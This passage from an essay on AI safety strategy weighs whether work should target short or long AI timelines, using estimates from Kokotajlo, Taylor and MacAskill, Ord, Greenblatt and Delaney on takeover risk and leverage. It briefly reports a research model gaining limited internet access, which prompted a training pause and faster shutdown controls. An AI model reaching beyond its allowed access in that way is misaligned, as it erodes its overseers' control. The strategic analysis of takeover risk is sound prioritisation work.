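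Which of them is right depends on why TAI is late. If progress is slow because every step is hard, takeoff should be slow too. If researchers are stuck because they lack one idea while computing power keeps growing, Kokotajlo's fast takeoff makes sense. But the evidence from 2026 fits Forethought's account of short timelines well, since AI is already speeding up AI research through software. On that account, Kokotajlo's argument from warning shots favours long timelines instead of short ones.

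At least one incident could count as a warning shot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is a serious response, but the pause lasted only eleven days and nothing comparable followed across the industry. OpenAI treated the incident as a warning, but it hardly served as the kind of alarm Kokotajlo was hoping for.

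The critic also asked what Kokotajlo could do differently depending on whether warning shots happened, since he couldn't control that. Kokotajlo replied with the black hole comparison and some illustrative numbers. If the chance of success is 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, he would probably raise the overall chance more by focusing on the worlds that have them.

Kokotajlo's conclusion doesn't follow from the starting odds alone, because the value of an effort depends on how much it changes them. Suppose a project would raise the chance of success from 10% to 11% in a world with warnings, and from 1% to 3% in a world without them. It would do twice as much good in the world without warnings, before accounting for how likely each world is. The conclusion holds only if effort adds more where the odds are already better.

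It sometimes does, as in the earlier model where nobody knows how much work safety requires and the chance of success is Φ(z). In that model, a small percentage increase in total work changes the chance of success in proportion to the height of the normal curve at z. That height is about 0.175 when the chance is 10% and 0.027 when it is 1%, so the same percentage increase raises the chance 6.6 times as much in the 10% world. If both worlds receive the same amount of work and the 1% world just has a harder problem, Kokotajlo is right by a wide margin.

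Now suppose the problem is equally hard in both worlds, and the chance of success is higher in one because more people are working on it. If the work required is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, raising the chance from 1% to 10% takes about eleven times as much work. One more researcher is then a much smaller percentage of the total in the 10% world and adds only 6.6/11, or 0.6, times as much to the chance of success as in the 1% world, so leverage is higher in the world with the worse odds.

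Warning shots could increase or reduce one person's influence. They bring in governments and companies that would otherwise have done little, which makes an extra safety researcher less important. But they also make people willing to adopt measures they had been ignoring. Someone drafting emergency rules for AI companies might achieve a great deal after a warning shot but nothing without one, so they should plan for worlds where one happens. A researcher working on a technical problem that hundreds of others would take up after a warning shot may have more influence in worlds without one.

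## What success is worth and how to divide the effort

The value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future is afterward, which may depend on when TAI arrives. Estimates of neglectedness and tractability leave this out. Preventing a takeover does less good, for example, if a handful of people then use AI to seize power.

Forethought, a research organisation, tried to put numbers on it in January 2026. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill considered three scenarios, in which AI becomes able to do all AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They separated two ways of doing good: lowering the chance of takeover, and improving the future people get if there is no takeover, for example by making coups harder. If P is the chance of avoiding takeover and K is the value of a future without one, an effort adds roughly

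(increase in P) × K + P × (increase in K).

K runs from 0, for a future as bad as AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. People who argue that short timelines deserve more attention are usually thinking of the increase in P. Taylor and MacAskill's main point was that K also differs between timelines.

### Estimating the value of a future without takeover

To estimate K, they assumed that nearly all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that four more things have to go right over the next century or so. First, no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling almost all the world's resources. Second, no other catastrophe occurs, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Third, enough people with good enough values have some power. Fourth, those people avoid going wrong as they think their values through, and strike workable bargains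 with people who want something else. They estimated the probability of each condition given that the earlier ones were met, so K is the product of the four probabilities.

| Chance of success | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
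| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Sound reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K, as stated in the note | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

For the first row, Taylor estimated how likely the US and China were to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. For 2027, she put 85% on the US and 10% on China. She put the chance of extreme concentration of power at 22% if the US had that lead and about 50% if China did. The total risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.237, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding it. For 2035, the total risk is 0.55 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.205. With the later date, the risk from the US is much lower, partly because a slower takeoff makes a coup harder, but the risk from China is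 three times as high.

Taylor's value for 2027 is therefore 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, against 0.27 for 2035. Removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 0.0021 in the first scenario and 0.0027 in the second. If the two are equally likely, someone should aim at 2027 only if

risk removed if 2027 ÷ risk removed if 2035 > 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29.

MacAskill's values are far lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, but only their ratio matters here, and it is 1.54. So if the two scenarios are equally likely, 2027 is the better target only for someone who could cut takeover risk by roughly 30–50% more there. Someone who thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035 should aim at 2027 even if they could cut only about three quarters as much risk there.

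The note has an arithmetic error in Taylor's total for 2045. Her four inputs, 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40, multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. With the corrected total, 2045 is still the least valuable scenario, but 2035 is worth about 75% more than 2045, not the 93% the note gives.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows that are hardest to judge. Taylor's estimate of the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power is only 5% higher for 2035 than for 2027, in relative terms. Her estimates for good enough values and for sound reflection and bargaining are 14% and 10% higher. MacAskill's estimates show the same pattern, with increases of 8%, 22% and 21%. Taylor called her numbers in the last three rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt especially unsure about the last row. Power also affects the third row, since a world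 run by a hundred people passes the test for concentration of power but might give nobody with good values a say.

The authors at first expected the longest timelines to have the best futures, because short ones looked chaotic. The exercise changed their minds, mostly because it made them think about China. But they thought a slightly different model, or the same model on a different day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They valued the idea of including K more than any estimate of it.

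Taylor and MacAskill argue that the US could lose its lead because China may learn to make advanced chips and because a later takeoff may depend more on expanding industrial production, which China does well. A LessWrong reader objected that their note hardly explains why the US would lose its lead. That is a bit harsh, but the note doesn't show how these reasons lead to a figure like 50% for 2045.

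Suppose the reader is right and China's chance of a decisive advantage stays at 10% on every timeline, with the US getting the rest of Taylor's 85% total for 2035. The chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power then rises from 80% to 87.5%, and K for 2035 rises to 0.30. This makes the 2035 scenario worth about 43% more than the 2027 one, up from 29%. So on this model, anyone who rejects the premise about China should find short timelines *less* attractive.

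### Different dates for different work

Taylor and MacAskill thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can work on preventing takeover right away plausibly meet the 30–50% threshold and should focus on shorter timelines. They thought funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a couple of years, and because a slower takeoff might leave a period when funders could hire huge numbers of human-level AI researchers while people can still control these AIs.

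For direct work, this fits with the earlier estimates of neglectedness. On Cotton-Barratt's direct-work model, eight more years of growth at 21% a year make a unit of work aimed at 2027 worth about 4.6 times as much as one aimed at 2035. Dividing by 1.29 or 1.54 to allow for the better future in 2035 still favours 2027 by a factor of 3 to 3.6. On his growth model, the later deadline does not reduce the value of work, so a 30–50% better future is enough to favour 2035.

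Work on improving a future without takeover is different, because its value is multiplied by P, the chance of avoiding takeover. The authors expected takeover to be less likely on longer timelines. In an invented example where P is 60% in 2027 and 80% in 2045, the same improvement in K is worth a third more in 2045. They weren't sure whether people could improve K by more if they had longer, because we will understand the problems better by 2045, but people worried about them now will probably have less influence over the projects that matter. They still tentatively recommended focusing on dates like 2045.

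The recommendation for direct work is already becoming outdated. When the note came out, the end of 2027 was almost two years away, at the bottom of the two-to-ten-year range it gives as best for preventing takeover. The end of 2027 is now less than thirteen months away. Someone who could have removed 1.5 points of risk in two years may remove less than half of that in one.

### Ord's case for slower projects

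In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord questioned whether people should choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed people disagree so much about the date that nobody should be confident that their own estimate is right, and individual forecasters, including Kokotajlo, also give wide distributions. Ord's median for TAI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from three to a hundred years.

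He later compared the situation to living near a volcano, in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others think it could be ten years or more. The town can't build defences against lava in a year, so it needs an evacuation plan. But if it plans only for evacuation and the eruption comes in year ten, it will have wasted time it could have used to build defences.

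Ord accepted that people should put somewhat more effort into short timelines than the probabilities alone would suggest, because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon. He suspected that some had already gone too far, but when he raised the idea in January, in a discussion called *Propose a debate topic*, he was talking mainly about effective altruists. He didn't think most citizens or politicians were neglecting long timelines.

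Ord's best example is his own decision not to write another book after *The Precipice*, which was about existential risk, because he thought there wasn't time. A book needs about five years to have much effect, because the author has to plan, sell and write it, then wait for the publisher and readers. But Ord thought there was only about a 1 in 5 chance of TAI within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about a fifth. He guessed that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have much effect, it would still be their best option about half the time after they allowed for AI timelines.

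The argument holds even if timelines are quite short. If the chance of TAI within five years were 50%, the book would keep half its value. At 80% it would keep a fifth, so a project with ten times the impact of the alternative would still be twice as good. Ord made much the same point in the interview, though most people don't have an option that is ten times better than their next best.

The 80% figure also doesn't account for neglectedness. A book that takes five years helps only if TAI comes later than that, and by then many more people will be working on the problem. Ord acknowledged this, and thought that for some kinds of direct work it matters more than the risk of being late. If neglectedness makes direct work now three times as valuable as the same work in five years, the book has to be 3 ÷ 0.8, or 3.75, times as good as the direct work, before either adjustment, to match its value.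 With an adjustment for lateness alone, it would have to be 1.25 times as good.

Ord also notes that by 2035 the leading AI companies may have changed, voters may be angry about unemployment, and US politics could be unrecognisable. He would therefore put less effort into plans that depend on the people in charge today, and be less willing to compromise his principles to please them. He would also avoid claims that could discredit the field if TAI arrives late.

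### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should focus on short ones. His probabilities were higher than Ord's: about 25% for full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He also thought short timelines had more leverage, because they are more neglected and it is easier to design something useful for a world that has changed less. He thought they were riskier too, and that most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. Finally, he expected people to think more clearly about problems that feel close and concrete.

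Greenblatt's most distinctive argument was that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if timelines are long, while work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if they are short. The rule of probability times leverage can include this. Suppose a project designed for short timelines achieves a fraction *s* of what a purpose-built project would achieve on long ones, and a project designed for long timelines achieves a fraction *l* of what a purpose-built one would achieve on short ones. If p is the credence in short timelines, aiming at them is better whenever

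leverage if short ÷ leverage if long > [(1 − p) ÷ p] × [(1 − s) ÷ (1 − l)].

With p at 30%, the old threshold was 2.3. If short-timelines work keeps half its value when timelines are long, and long-timelines work keeps only a fifth of its value when they are short, the threshold falls to about 1.5. If the two fractions are equal, they cancel out, however large they are, so showing that safety research is useful on any timeline isn't enough to change the threshold.

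Work that would help if TAI came soon would often help if it came later too. Methods for supervising AI systems, tools for understanding their internal workings and rules for AI companies could all help whether TAI comes in 2028 or 2040. But safety research that depends on the details of current models might be useless if a different kind of AI replaces them. Other work needs more time to have an effect. Teaching schoolchildren about AI risk, or helping someone win a first local election in the hope that they reach high office, would do very little by 2028.

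One LessWrong commenter doubted that focusing on short timelines is harmless if timelines turn out to be long. The commenter had the impression that Anthropic and other companies justify racing by arguing that powerful AI may be close, so safety-minded people should be at the frontier, and that these companies then push the frontier forward. Someone replied that the companies' employees have no power over how AI goes, because the companies exist to build AGI and can't choose to slow down. The commenter answered that people still decide whether to work for these companies or fund them.

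That reply does little to rescue the racing argument.

If acting on short timelines means building AI faster, it makes short timelines more likely and leaves everyone less time to prepare. In the formula, *s* could even be negative, because the work would do harm if TAI would otherwise have been far off. This is a reason not to join or fund the race, but a much weaker reason not to write emergency plans or study how to supervise AI systems. Greenblatt himself thought that people working on short timelines should consider how their work could backfire if timelines are longer.

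The counterargument Kokotajlo took most seriously was that much more of the work should go into improving futures without takeover, and that this work has more leverage on long timelines. He accepted neither claim but was very uncertain. MacAskill's numbers give some support to the first. If K is about 0.05, a future without takeover could in principle be twenty times better, while someone who already gives a 60% chance of avoiding takeover can raise the total value by at most two thirds by eliminating the risk of takeover. The larger potential gain doesn't mean that anyone knows how to achieve it.

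### Work that can wait

Even if long timelines are more important, it may make sense to work on short ones first. One EA Forum commenter said this is because work for short timelines has to happen now, while most work for long timelines can be done later if timelines turn out to be long. The hypothetical group of 500 people reached a similar plan by counting hours.

Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, added that it is easier to switch from short-timelines plans to long-timelines plans than the other way round. Someone who prepares for 2028 has years to make a new plan if timelines turn out to be longer, but preparing for 2040 may leave no time to do so if they turn out to be shorter. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence or needs time to grow, such as building a community or negotiating some international agreements.

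A movement that grows by 20% a year will be 6.2 times its original size after ten years. If its founders wait five years to start, it will be only 2.5 times its original size by the same date, and extra money at the end may not make up the difference. So the important date for each long project is the latest one on which it could start and still be ready. If TAI arrives in 2037, a three-year research project can wait until 2034, but a ten-year diplomatic effort has to start next year.

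Delaney also described two opposite ways in which a person's estimate of takeover risk might affect whether they focus on short or long timelines. Suppose takeover is 40% likely in the earliest fifth of possible timelines and 10% likely in the rest. Each group then contributes 8 percentage points to the total risk, so half of it falls in the earliest fifth, which seems to favour short timelines. But if takeover is 95% likely in the earliest fifth and 70% likely in the rest, 96% of the worlds without takeover have later timelines, which seems to favour long ones. As with warning shots, the starting odds alone don't determine which timelines to focus on.

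Overall, Delaney thought the case for short timelines was a bit stronger and suggested focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that the relevant AI will have arrived. That date was early 2029 on Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast. On Ord's, it would be around 2033 if we interpolate between his 1 in 5 chance within five years and his median of 2038. So people who follow the same rule can make very different plans. Delaney called the rule very simplistic and noted that in theory people should add up the effects of their actions across all timelines.

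### Who should prepare for which date

People with the same forecast may still need different plans. Delaney thought that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones. Ord agreed that people should specialise. The field needs someone preparing for each plausible date, but no one person needs to prepare for all of them. Someone who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because TAI might come first.

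The respondent in the 2020 thread who planned for TAI in four to twenty-five years had a separate reason for the upper limit. Planning done in 2020 would be much less relevant to TAI that arrived late in the respondent's life or after their death. The range ran from 2024 to 2045, so the lower limit has already passed. If the respondent spent those first four years gaining skills and contacts, they may now have good reason to work on TAI arriving in less than four years, a possibility they ignored in 2020.

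One LessWrong reader found Ord's essay heartening for people who are too young or have too few resources to help if timelines are short. The reader pointed out that a student can abandon a degree to try to stop superintelligence only once, so they should do it when it matters.

In another answer in the 2020 thread, a commenter rejected the division between short and long timelines, arguing that the long run is just a series of short runs, so the way to influence it is to have influence at the pivotal moments. Someone replied that this is true but not always useful, because you have to know which moments will be pivotal and what kind of influence will help, and be in a position to use it when they come. People who lack this knowledge or position need a plan for getting it, which may take years. People who have influence now but don't expect to keep it can use it to make sure that others with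 the right knowledge are in place later, which may do more good than trying to be there themselves.
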